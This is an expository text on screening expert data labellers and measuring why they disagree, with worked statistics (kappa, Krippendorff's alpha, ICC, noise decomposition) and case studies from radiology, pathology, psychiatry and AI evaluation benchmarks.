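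Many developers now buy expert labels from a company and may never meet the experts. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how urgently patients need care, hired ten physicians through Centaur Labs and paid $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. In *Quality Assured* (2024), a study of image labelling, four annotation companies chose the workers themselves, which the paper describes as their typical practice. A buyer can still ask for the screening test and everyone's scores, or send the company some images with known answers and check the labels it returns.

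Centaur Labs also runs a phone app on which anyone can label medical images for prizes. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, used the app to classify lung ultrasound clips. Some of the clips had known labels, and the app showed users the right answer after each of these. An opinion counted only if the user had been right on at least 80% of the last 50 such clips. Of 426 users, 114 contributed opinions that counted, and 54 of those 114 users reported no medical experience.

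The majority vote of these users matched the reference on 87.9% of 198 test clips. Six trained experts each matched it on between 77% and 91% of clips, averaging 85%. However, the reference was those same six experts' majority opinion, so the users had learned to agree with them and may have learned their mistakes. The study also compares a vote among many users with experts working alone, and some of its authors work for Centaur Labs. Still, the study shows that people with strong credentials can differ by 14 percentage points in how often they match the reference on one narrow task.

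### False credentials and answers from a language model

People who label data online can easily claim qualifications they don't have, and an app that asks users to report their own medical experience has no other evidence of it. A manager can catch many false claims by checking names against a public register of doctors and confirming on a video call that the applicant is the person on the register, but these checks don't guarantee that the same person will do the labelling.

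A licensed physician may also paste the cases into a language model and submit its answers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. That rate doesn't apply to radiologists marking films, but today's models are far better, so the temptation to use them is greater.

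Answers copied from an AI model do the most damage in an evaluation. If the labels come from the model under test, or from one trained on similar data, the model's score partly measures its agreement with itself. An ordinary entrance test may not catch copying, because a labeller who copies from a good model will pass. A manager can add cases to the test that current models get wrong, using the same filter as Humanity's Last Exam. Someone who keeps giving the same wrong answers as the models on those cases is probably copying.

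### What developers should disclose

CLAIM, a checklist for research on AI in medical imaging, calls for reporting the number and qualifications of the people who supplied the labels, as does the FDA's 2025 draft guidance. CLAIM also calls for reporting their instructions and training. Its 2024 update recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth".

STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the general STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Under the general checklist, researchers should explain why they chose the reference standard and describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it. They should also state whether the people who assessed the reference standard could see the results of the test under study. This matters because a radiologist who has seen the model's answer is no longer an independent check on it.

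Practice lags behind these requests, at least outside medicine. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) cites a review of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers report how much labellers agreed without taking their expertise into account. Since qualifications predict accuracy only loosely, developers should publish each labeller's test score alongside their qualifications.

### A screening test for radiologists

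Suppose a developer needs radiologists to label chest X-rays for pneumonia. She begins with credentials, because they are easy to check and exclude most people who couldn't do the work. Applicants must have a current licence, which she confirms with the register, and read chest X-rays every week.

She then needs X-rays with known answers. A hospital gives her X-rays of patients who had a CT scan within a day. None of these X-rays are on the internet, where a language model might have learned from them. Half of the patients have pneumonia, because at the clinic's proportion of one in five, an applicant who answered "no" to every X-ray would score 80%. The test should include some X-rays that looked normal to the doctor who ordered the scan, or it will contain only the obvious cases. Applicants take the test under supervision and see the same clinical information they will have when labelling.

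The number of films determines how much a score means. If an applicant's true accuracy is p and she reads n films, the 95% margin of error on her score is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 80%, this is 18 percentage points with 20 films and 8 points with 100. The developer sets the pass mark at 80%, and the chance of passing is then as follows:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing with 20 films | Chance of passing with 100 films |
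|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% | almost none |
| 70% | 24% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

Twenty films are enough to exclude people who are guessing, but not mediocre readers. If half of 100 applicants have a true accuracy of 70% and half have 90%, about 60 will pass the 20-film test, including 12 of the weaker readers. About 51 will pass the 100-film test, including only one weaker reader. At two minutes a film and $200 an hour, the 100-film test costs about $670 per applicant. The developer can save money by giving everyone 20 films, dropping those who score below 60%, and giving the other 80 films only to those who are left.

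She should also check sensitivity and specificity separately, because an applicant can reach 80% overall while missing a third of the pneumonias. Each figure comes from only half of the films, so its margin of error is about 11 points even with the long test. After hiring, she can mix a few films with known answers into the ordinary work to catch labellers who become careless or hand the job to somebody else.

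The five radiologists who split three to two might all have passed this test. If one of the three who said "pneumonia" had scored 84% and one of the two who disagreed had scored 88%, the difference would be well within the margin of error. A test of a hundred films can screen out weak readers, but it is too small to rank the good ones.

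## Measuring how far the experts agree

Radiologists who have all passed the same test will still disagree about some films. Before deciding what to do with those films, the developer needs to know how common they are. If the radiologists split on 2 films in 100, she can probably safely discard them, but if they split on 30, discarding them would leave her with a dataset of easy cases.

### Collecting labels that can be compared

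To measure how far experts agree, at least two of them have to label the same items. Suppose 1,000 films are divided among five radiologists, 200 each, which is the cheapest way to label them all. If three of the five would see pneumonia on a particular film and two would not, its label depends on which radiologist reads it, and nothing in the dataset marks the film as disputed. If the budget won't cover a second reading of every film, a second reading of a random sample is enough to measure the disagreement.

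The experts also have to work without seeing one another's answers. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), three internationally recognised pathologists each diagnosed 240 breast biopsies without seeing the others' answers or any earlier diagnosis. All three agreed on 180. They then met and discussed the other 60 until they had one diagnosis for each. The final diagnoses alone would not show that the pathologists had disagreed on those 60.

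Experts who judge a model's work should not know which model produced it, but this is hard to guarantee. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's. The researchers removed the models' names, but Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok, and Claude often wrote in the first person. Two graders who both like Claude might then agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Tight deadlines can also inflate agreement, as James notes, because people in a hurry make more superficial judgements.

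### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two experts give the same label. With more than two experts, it is the share of pairs who agree. Five radiologists form ten pairs. If three of them label a film "pneumonia" and two label it "no pneumonia", three pairs agree on "pneumonia" and one pair on "no pneumonia", so agreement is 40%.

Some agreement is luck. Two people who call nearly every film normal will agree on most films even if neither looks at them. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

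κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected by chance if each expert gave the same number of positive labels, but to films picked at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two radiologists agree on 90 of 100 films. If each calls 10 films positive, by chance they would both call a film positive 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and negative 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement, P_e, is therefore 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. If each calls 50 films positive, P_e is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

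| | Each calls 10 films positive | Each calls 50 films positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say pneumonia | 5 | 45 |
| Only one says pneumonia | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no pneumonia | 85 | 45 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The gap arises because, when one radiologist reports pneumonia, the other agrees only half the time in the left-hand column but nine times out of ten in the right-hand column. The 90% agreement in the left-hand column comes mostly from films that both radiologists called normal, and they would have agreed on most of those by chance.

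Some statisticians call it a paradox that kappa can be low when experts agree on 90% of items. James mentions an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.88 for the first pair and 0.80 for the second, whereas kappa ranks them the other way round. Kappa is more useful to a developer who wants to find pneumonia, because AC1 is higher for the pair who seldom find the same cases. But a kappa from a clinic where few patients are ill isn't comparable with one from a ward where half are, so it is best to publish the counts as well. Kappa is also imprecise when positives are rare. With 100 films, its margin of error is roughly 0.33 for the first pair and 0.12 for the second.

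### Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC

Cohen's kappa applies to two experts who have both labelled every item. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of experts and copes with missing labels:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, so on a five-point scale a 1 against a 5 can count for more than a 4 against a 5. For the two radiologists who each call 10 films positive, D_o is 0.10, D_e is about 0.18 and alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

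When experts give scores on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

V_items is the variance between items, V_raters is the variance from some experts scoring everything higher than others do, and V_error is the rest. Statisticians call this version ICC(2,1). Another version, ICC(3,1), leaves out V_raters. Suppose two radiologists score the severity of pneumonia out of 100, and one always gives exactly 10 points more than the other. If the variance between patients is 100, V_raters is 50 and V_error is 0. ICC(3,1) is then 1, while ICC(2,1) is 100 / 150, or 0.67. If the hospital treats everyone who scores above 60, the lower figure is the relevant one, because whether some patients get treatment will depend on which radiologist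 scores them.

If every radiologist overrates films from one old machine, both versions count the result as a difference between patients.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

One response to low agreement is to average several experts' scores. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to judge how far this helps. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from language models to invented messages about mental health, using eight five-point scales that included empathy and severity of potential harm. They trained together for 90 minutes and then worked independently, without knowing which model had written which reply. The ICC for a single psychiatrist, pooled over all the scales, was 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies.

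The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the ICC for the average of k raters:

ICC_k = k × ICC_1 / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC_1)

For three psychiatrists this is 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. The number of raters needed to reach a target R is:

k = R × (1 − ICC_1) / (ICC_1 × (1 − R))

Reaching a target reliability of 0.80 requires (0.8 × 0.731) / (0.269 × 0.2) = 10.9 raters, so the developer would need eleven psychiatrists. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the limits of AI clear, where the single-rater ICC was 0.087. Reaching 0.80 on that scale would take about 42 psychiatrists.

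These numbers are only useful if the psychiatrists' differences are random. If two of them give a reply 4 and 2 because each has made a small random error in applying a shared standard, 3 is probably a better score than either, and adding more people will cancel more of the errors. But on the scale for AI's limits, the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 in 170 cases, and in 163 of them the strictest gave the same reply a 2. Random errors don't produce that pattern, and they push alpha towards zero, not below it, whereas alpha on this scale was −0.203. The psychiatrists were applying different standards. An average of eleven would be more stable, because another eleven from the same profession would probably produce a similar one. But it would mix their standards in whatever proportions the developer happened to recruit, and perhaps no psychiatrist would defend the result.

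### Experts who contradict themselves

Experts also disagree with their own earlier answers. *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017) describes a study in which pathologists from eight US states read the same 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites the study's finding that pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and only 53% of cases of atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer).

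Pathologists agree with their own earlier readings more often when the task is narrower and the time between readings is shorter. Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, report on courses held in 2016 and 2017. Pathologists learned to estimate the share of tumour cells that carry a protein called PD-L1, which helps doctors decide who gets a particular cancer drug. The next day they rescored 15 of the slides under new identifiers. Of 4,441 repeat readings, 4.1% moved across the 1% cut-off and 8.6% moved across the 50% cut-off. The trainers had chosen many slides close to the cut-offs, which would tend to raise these figures. But the pathologists had just been taught a single method, and some may have recognised slides from the day before, which would tend to lower them.

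Experts seem to agree with their own earlier judgements less as the gap between readings grows. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features*, self-agreement about the features of breast lumps fell from a kappa of 0.77 after one month to 0.66 after two and 0.56 after three. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode's function in the story. The expert had devised the labelling scheme, but the kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29 between readings five weeks to ten months apart. This was one reader on an unusually interpretive task.

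Self-agreement shows how much disagreement to expect between experts who have the same standards. Suppose two radiologists would give the same yes-or-no answer to every film, except that each departs from it at random on 10% of films. They will agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of films, and each will agree with her own earlier answers at the same rate. If colleagues agree on 82% of films and each agrees with herself on 82%, there is no sign that their standards differ. If each agrees with herself on 95% but colleagues still agree on only 82%, random error cannot explain most of their disagreement. A developer can measure self-agreement by putting some old films back into the queue after a few months, under new file names.

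### How much experts agree in practice

The best-known figures for breast biopsies, from Elmore and colleagues, are more than a decade old. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 practising pathologists each read 60 of the 240 biopsies that the panel of three had diagnosed. They matched the panel's final diagnosis 75.3% of the time, with a rate of 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia. Before the panel's own members discussed the atypia cases, they had matched their eventual consensus on 80% of them.

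In psychiatry, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) tested the diagnoses in a new edition of the American diagnostic manual. At eleven academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because patients told the two clinicians different things.

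In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility by using written cases. They asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose up to two of nine cases each. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, and alpha was 0.48. Agreement varied widely between cases. For one case, 94% of doctors chose bipolar disorder. For another, which the researchers had written to depict schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Fully trained psychiatrists did not agree with one another significantly more than residents did.

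Boberg and colleagues also show that the adjectives used to describe kappa values have no fixed meaning. In the 1970s, Spitzer and Fleiss regarded only kappas above 0.7 as satisfactory, so the 0.57 they reported for schizophrenia fell short. In the DSM-5 field trials, the kappa for schizophrenia was lower, at 0.46, but it was rated "good" because that label applied to anything from 0.40 to 0.59.

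OpenAI's HealthBench also includes a large set of physicians' judgements for checking its graders. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's reply and one of 34 criteria, and physicians judge whether the reply meets the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they answered "met" 77% of the time, two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Corrected for chance, their agreement is just under 0.4, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

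OpenAI also had GPT-4.1 grade the same replies and compared its grades with the physicians'. Physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time, and with the model at about the same rate. This range must come from a different calculation, since 77.5% of all cases were undisputed. Replacing a physician with the model therefore changes the grades about as much as replacing her with another physician, but this doesn't show that any of them is right.

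In GDPval, experts compared work on 220 tasks, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues report that two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, while their automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. If one judgement is a tie and the other is a win or a loss, the pair counts as half an agreement. On this measure, chance agreement is at least 50%, so the experts' agreement corrected for chance is at most 0.42. The researchers say that kappa and alpha apply less directly because the scores are ordered, but James lists alpha as suitable for ordered scores. The experts agreed most about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. The models they graded date from 2025 or earlier, so agreement about today's models may be lower.

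NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how far its reviewers agree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, in 2014, when the organisers sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, and that the committees in a 2021 repeat disagreed on 23.0%. Two committees accepting 22.7% of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so the reviewers did only about a third better than chance. They agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the shared papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but both picked only 3 of the same papers.

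In the table below, "≈" marks a rough calculation from the published rates.

| Study | Who judged what | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmore and colleagues, read 2011–14 | 115 pathologists against a panel of three; 240 biopsies in four categories | 75.3% | ≈ 0.66 |
| *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, 2013 | Two clinicians interviewing the same patient separately | – | 0.20 to 0.46 for the three diagnoses above |
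| Boberg and colleagues, 2025 survey | 1,038 doctors; nine written psychiatric cases | 55% | 0.48 |
| Jafari and colleagues, 2026 | Three psychiatrists; 360 chatbot replies on eight scales | – | 0.15 (alpha) |
| HealthBench, in Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians; 29,511 cases, met or not met | 77.5% of cases undisputed | ≈ just under 0.4 |
| GDPval, in Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals comparing work on 220 tasks | 70.8%, ties counting half | ≈ 0.42 at most |
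| NeurIPS 2014 | Two committees; 166 papers | 74.1% | – |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Two committees; papers sent to both | 77.0% | ≈ 0.35 |

The table can't show which profession agrees most, because the figures depend heavily on the cases. Elmore and colleagues deliberately made 30% of their biopsies atypia, the hardest category. Their pathologists matched the panel on 87% of the benign cases and 84% of the DCIS cases. If a hospital's biopsies were 65% benign, 5% atypia, 10% DCIS and 20% invasive cancer, the same pathologists would match the panel about 87% of the time overall, with the same rate of agreement in each category.

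## Finding out why the experts disagree

A developer who learns that her radiologists disagree on 20% of films needs to know why they disagree before she can decide what to do. Asking them to reread the films would help if they had been careless, but it would waste money if they had been using the word "pneumonia" for different things.

### Six ways to reach a split vote

Suppose again that three of five radiologists report pneumonia on a film and two do not. The simplest explanation is that somebody made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong box or overlooking a shadow she would have noticed on another day. Or one of the three may consistently report pneumonia for shadows that her colleagues consider too faint.

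The radiologists may also lack information. A hazy patch at the base of a lung can be pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart, and it helps to know whether the patient has a fever. If the developer left out the patient's history, the radiologists have to guess at it and may guess differently. Unclear instructions can also make them disagree. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", two radiologists who would both write "possible pneumonia" in a report may tick different boxes.

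Some cases can't be settled with current knowledge, even when the experts have all the available information. In January 2020, for example, no radiologist could have known which patterns on a film were typical of Covid-19.

Finally, the radiologists may have a framework disagreement, meaning that each consistently applies a different standard. Two radiologists might both think there is a 40% chance that the patient has pneumonia. One reports it because a missed pneumonia can kill, and the other doesn't because she reports only what she thinks is more likely than not. In the data, the radiologist who reports pneumonia at 40% may look just like a lenient one. But a lenient reader who learns that she reports pneumonia twice as often as her colleagues will probably want to adjust, while someone with a considered standard will defend it.

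### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of unwanted variation in professional judgements. Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements. Pattern noise comes from people reacting differently to particular cases, and occasion noise comes from the same person judging the same case differently at different times.

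Suppose radiologists score the severity of pneumonia out of 100, and a large group of them would give a certain film 50 on average. One radiologist gives it 58. She scores films 5 points higher than her colleagues in general, which is level noise. She adds another 4 points to this one because she worries more than most about elderly patients, which is pattern noise. She is also in a hurry today and lands 1 point below her own usual score, which is occasion noise. If the three parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up:

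V_noise = V_level + V_pattern + V_occasion

A developer can measure level noise by comparing the radiologists' averages on the same films, and occasion noise by having them reread some films. The remaining disagreement is pattern noise. These measurements don't show why the radiologists disagree. A constant gap between two radiologists might come from leniency, a deliberately chosen standard or different readings of the instructions. Pattern noise might come from gaps in skill or different guesses about the patient. To find the cause, someone usually has to ask the experts, or change the task and see whether they still disagree.

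### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari and colleagues asked the three psychiatrists why their scores for 360 chatbot replies to invented messages agreed so poorly. The messages covered ten kinds of risk, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide or going along with a delusion, and varied in how ill the writer seemed and how openly they described the problem. Four language models replied to each message. Before scoring the replies, the psychiatrists had discussed the five-point scales and compared practice scores in a 90-minute training session. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087, for how well a reply respected the boundaries of an AI's role, to 0.295, for active listening.

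To see where the psychiatrists disagreed most, the researchers calculated how far the three scores for each reply were from their mean. The average distance was largest for replies about hallucinations (0.602), suicidal thoughts (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564), and smallest for replies about ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox, because the experts agreed least where a bad reply could do the most damage. But the psychiatrists disagreed about ADHD replies too. If two of them give a reply 4 and the third gives it 3, the distance is 0.44, close to the ADHD average. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was a modest 0.137, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. If the researchers chose that pair after seeing the ranking, the evidence for a difference is weaker than the interval suggests.

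After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A, who gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19, asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and generally passed replies that couldn't. Psychiatrist B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed even a safe reply if it was so cold that the person would close the chat. Psychiatrist C, who averaged 3.64, stressed that a reply suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another.

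The psychiatrists' outlooks conflicted most on the boundaries scale, where C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have resolved the disagreement, because one of the psychiatrists would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy.

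But the wording of the scale may explain much of this disagreement. A 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A 2 meant the reply had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI meets half of each description. A seems to have scored it on one half and C on the other. If the form had included separate questions on whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care, A and C might have agreed on nearly every answer. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing reminder matters, but the developer would have known that was what they disagreed about.

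The claim that a single outlook explains all of C's scores also has a problem. Jafari and colleagues take C's high averages on the two harm scales, 4.73 and 4.78, to mean that C thought the replies especially dangerous. In their published rubric, however, a 5 means no harm. By that rubric, C thought the replies safer than the others did, and B, with averages of 3.94 and 3.96, worried most about harm. C's demand for an explicit reminder doesn't depend on these scores.

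Another weakness of interviews held after scoring is that people may not know why they gave the scores they did. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's own stated criteria to facts about their background made the model less accurate for seven experts, more accurate for one and no different for one. The model may have been bad at using written criteria, but the experts had also written them after scoring, and Lin and colleagues suspect that some were rationalising. C's explanation is easier to test because the psychiatrists' scores are public. If it is right, the few replies that C scored above 2 should be the ones that contain the reminder.

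### What clearer instructions can do

Clinicians can agree much better than these psychiatrists did, even about suicide. Spring Health, a mental health company, is developing a test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations after little training. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The researchers blamed the limited training and answer options that were hard to tell apart.

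They revised the rubric and tried again. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) report that six clinicians, after training, rated 90 conversations using a form with 30 defined items, with three clinicians rating each conversation. On this attempt, the clinicians differed 25% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. The clinicians and conversations had changed as well as the instructions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new form.

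The revised rubric also settles the question that divided A and C. Under its rules, a chatbot that fails to say it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. A clinician with C's views can apply that rule correctly and still think it wrong. Clear instructions can therefore produce agreement about the labels while leaving a framework disagreement in place. The labels then reflect the view that the rubric's writers chose. In this case the writers and all six clinicians worked for the same company, yet the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

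### 186 physicians and missing context

Physicians in HealthBench gave yes-or-no answers about whether replies met the criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to find out why those answers varied. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4%, which is the level expected from noise. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading habits, the rate of disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

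That leaves 81.8%, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe as pattern noise plus occasion noise. But their model has no term for the case, meaning the particular reply to a particular conversation. Suppose the criterion is "asks how long the fever has lasted", and one reply includes that question while another doesn't. If every physician marks both replies correctly, the marks differ between the replies even though the physicians agree. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains this variation, so it is included in the 81.8%.

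The published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians who judge the same reply disagree about 22% of the time. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance among physicians' answers to the same question is half that rate, or 0.110. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 61% of the total variance of 0.1807, or about 58% after subtracting the 2.4% for level noise. The other 23 or so points of the 81.8% come from real differences between replies.

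| Source of variation in the answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Some replies meet a criterion better than others do | ≈ 23% |
| Some physicians are more lenient in general (level noise) | 2.4% |
| Physicians differ in other ways (pattern and occasion noise) | ≈ 58% |

The top two rows add up to about 39%, which fits the chance-corrected agreement of just under 0.4 in the previous section. Pattern and occasion noise are still the largest source, but their corrected share is 58% rather than 82%.

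Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for what makes a dispute more likely. Separately from the grading, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity. Where information was missing or the user's wording was ambiguous, they disagreed on 28.0%, and the odds of a dispute were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06).

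Real medical ambiguity made no difference, probably because the physicians were grading replies rather than answering the medical questions themselves. Even if nobody knows which of two treatments is better, physicians can agree that a reply admits this. On a chest X-ray, however, the label is the answer to the medical question, so an ambiguous case would probably divide radiologists.

The effect of missing information is also less certain than the odds ratio of 2.55 suggests. That figure comes directly from the raw rates, so it isn't adjusted for the criteria physicians were applying, and conversations with missing information may have had harder criteria. Researchers could test this by supplying the missing information in a random half of those conversations. Even if the effect is real, the kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

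The researchers also could not predict which cases were disputed from the text of the cases. Simple features such as the length of the reply gave an AUC of 0.58, and a numerical representation of the whole text did no better than guessing. A developer with similar data would need a second physician to find out which cases are disputed.

### Why the two studies differ

Who the expert is matters a great deal in one of these studies and hardly at all in the other. The form of the questions may be part of the reason. A five-point scale leaves each expert to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, whereas a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for personal standards. Physicians had also already agreed that HealthBench's criteria were worth applying, which would have removed some framework disagreements before grading began.

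The number of experts also matters, because with only three, one unusual person can dominate the result. On the boundaries scale, the averages were 3.82 for A, 3.54 for B and 2.13 for C. Without C, the largest gap between averages would have been 0.28 points instead of 1.69.

With 186 physicians, the estimate of general leniency is much more reliable, but it can hide physicians' standards for a single criterion. A physician who is strict about disclaimers and easy on tone may have an average close to everyone else's. C's scores show the same thing on a small scale, since they are the lowest of the three for boundaries and empathy but the highest on the harm scales. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, the criterion's 15.8% share split in half. This suggests that physicians' own standards for particular criteria account for about 8 of the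 58 points for pattern and occasion noise, over three times the figure for general leniency.

A study that could decide between these explanations would have the same experts judge the same replies on both kinds of form. It would need at least about 20 experts with different outlooks, who would each write down their standards before seeing any replies. The researchers would supply extra information about the user for a random half of the conversations. After a few weeks, the experts would judge some of the replies again, which they didn't do in either study.

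If frameworks are the main cause, experts who wrote down similar standards should agree with one another much more than with the rest, and each should give the same answers when asked again. If occasion noise is the main cause, experts should contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict their colleagues. For yes-or-no answers, the share of disagreement that is occasion noise equals the rate at which experts contradict themselves divided by the rate at which they contradict their colleagues. If physicians differ from their own earlier answers on 11% of replies and from their colleagues on 22%, occasion noise accounts for half of the disagreement.

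### Which disputes survive discussion

Another way to learn why experts disagree is to let them see one another's reasons, because slips should disappear quickly and framework disagreements should not. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tried this with 36 sleep technologists working in panels of three. Each panel labelled one patient's night of brain waves and other signals, assigning every 30-second window to one of five stages, such as deep sleep or dreaming (REM) sleep.

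The panels disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows, or 44%. The members then took turns reviewing the disputed windows and reading their colleagues' written reasons. After three rounds they still disagreed on 1,667, so they had settled 63% of the disputes.

The cause of a dispute can differ from what makes it hard to settle. Panels disagreed more often about windows in which many frequencies were mixed together, but they also settled those disputes more easily. Windows in which the main rhythm kept changing caused no more disputes than others, but those disputes were harder to settle. Panels also disagreed more, and settled their disputes less often, when some members had switched on a frequency filter and others hadn't. In an early face-to-face session, adjusting the display sometimes ended a dispute without further argument, because the experts had been looking at different pictures of the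 same data.

The best predictor of a lasting dispute was whether the experts cited different features of the signal. If only some members of a panel mentioned slow waves, which are typical of deep sleep, the odds that the dispute would last were about 167 times as high (the model's coefficient is 5.12, and e^5.12 ≈ 167). Part of this effect comes from the method, because the experts had to support each label with a rule from the scoring manual. The rules name the features, so experts who still chose different stages would usually cite different features. The result is still useful for finding definitions that may need sharpening. If two technologists can't agree whether a window contains slow waves, the manual may need to define slow waves more clearly.

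Schaekermann and colleagues also found more disputes, and more lasting ones, on panels that mixed people with more than five years' experience and people with less. But there were only 12 panels, and no two labelled the same night's recording, so the mixed panels may have had harder recordings.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Labels from language models can be a cheap source of evidence about whether the item or the labeller caused a disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels that people and models gave to the same texts. The models disagreed with people, and with one another, much more on texts that also divided the people. So if several models disagree about an item that has divided the experts, the cause is more likely to be the item or the instructions than a careless expert. This evidence is not conclusive, because models learn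 from human writing and may have picked up the experts' competing standards.

It is better to start by asking each of the five radiologists what she sees on the disputed film and how likely she thinks pneumonia is. If all five describe the same shadow and put the chance at about 40%, they agree about the film and differ only over how likely pneumonia must be before they say "yes". If two never mention the shadow, they may have missed it, and the developer can ask them to look again.

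| Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The expert corrects her answer when she sees the item again | Ask for a second reading of disputed items |
| Persistently lenient or strict rater | Her average differs from her colleagues' on the same items, and she wants to adjust when she learns this | Show her the gap and retrain her, or correct her scores for it |
| Missing information | Experts make different assumptions about the case, and agree more once they know the facts | Give everyone the same history, earlier images and display settings |
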